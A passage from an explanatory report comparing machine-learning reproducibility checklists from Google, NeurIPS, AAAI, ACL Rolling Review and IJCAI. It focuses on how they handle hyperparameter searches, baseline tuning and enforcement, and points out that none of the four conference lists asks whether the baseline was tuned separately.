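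ACL Rolling Review, which reviews research on language processing, asks for the results of the whole hyperparameter search, even if it was stopped early. Authors also have to make clear whether each score is a mean, a maximum or the result of a single run. Its checklist draws on one by Dodge and colleagues. An earlier checklist for the same field, which *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) describes, listed the number of training runs, the bounds for each hyperparameter, the number of search trials and the method of choosing. The *Reproducibility* guidelines from IJCAI, an artificial-intelligence conference, require the number and range of hyperparameter values only for the top grade, "convincing", so a paper can be graded "credible" without them.

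| Check | Google | NeurIPS | AAAI | ACL Rolling Review | IJCAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tuning of the baseline | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Runs per method | advice on how many | total compute | values per hyperparameter | results of the whole search | values per hyperparameter, top grade only |
| Ranges and edges | both | no | ranges | no | ranges, top grade only |
| Data that chose the winner | test data last | data splits and how authors chose | selection criterion | which dataset | selection criterion, top grade only |
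| Seeds | rerun the best configuration | error bars and their source | number of runs, spread and tests | mean, maximum or single run | no |
| Training length | signs that training was unfinished | no | no | no | no |
| Wording of the claim | caveats for fixed hyperparameters | claims match the results | opinion separate from fact | scope of the claims | no |

None of the four conference lists includes a question about whether the baseline had its own search. Suppose a paper runs both methods at one shared configuration with five seeds each, lists every hyperparameter and reports its error bars correctly. It could give honest, satisfactory answers to all four lists even if its whole result came from a tuning gap. The question is missing partly because the lists have to serve every kind of paper, including those with no baseline to tune. But one more question, about how many configurations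 the authors tried for each method, would be easy to answer and would reveal most tuning gaps.

The lists are also more requests for information than requirements. NeurIPS rejects papers that leave out the checklist, but a "no" with a reason is generally not grounds for rejection. ACL Rolling Review has a similar policy, although it rejects submissions that systematically omit both the relevant sections and a justification. IJCAI does not require authors to submit its form. AAAI's rules for its 2027 conference are stricter. Authors must upload the checklist with the paper, reviewers see it, and their judgement of reproducibility counts towards the decision. Reviewers are to give no credit for a promise to release code after acceptance.
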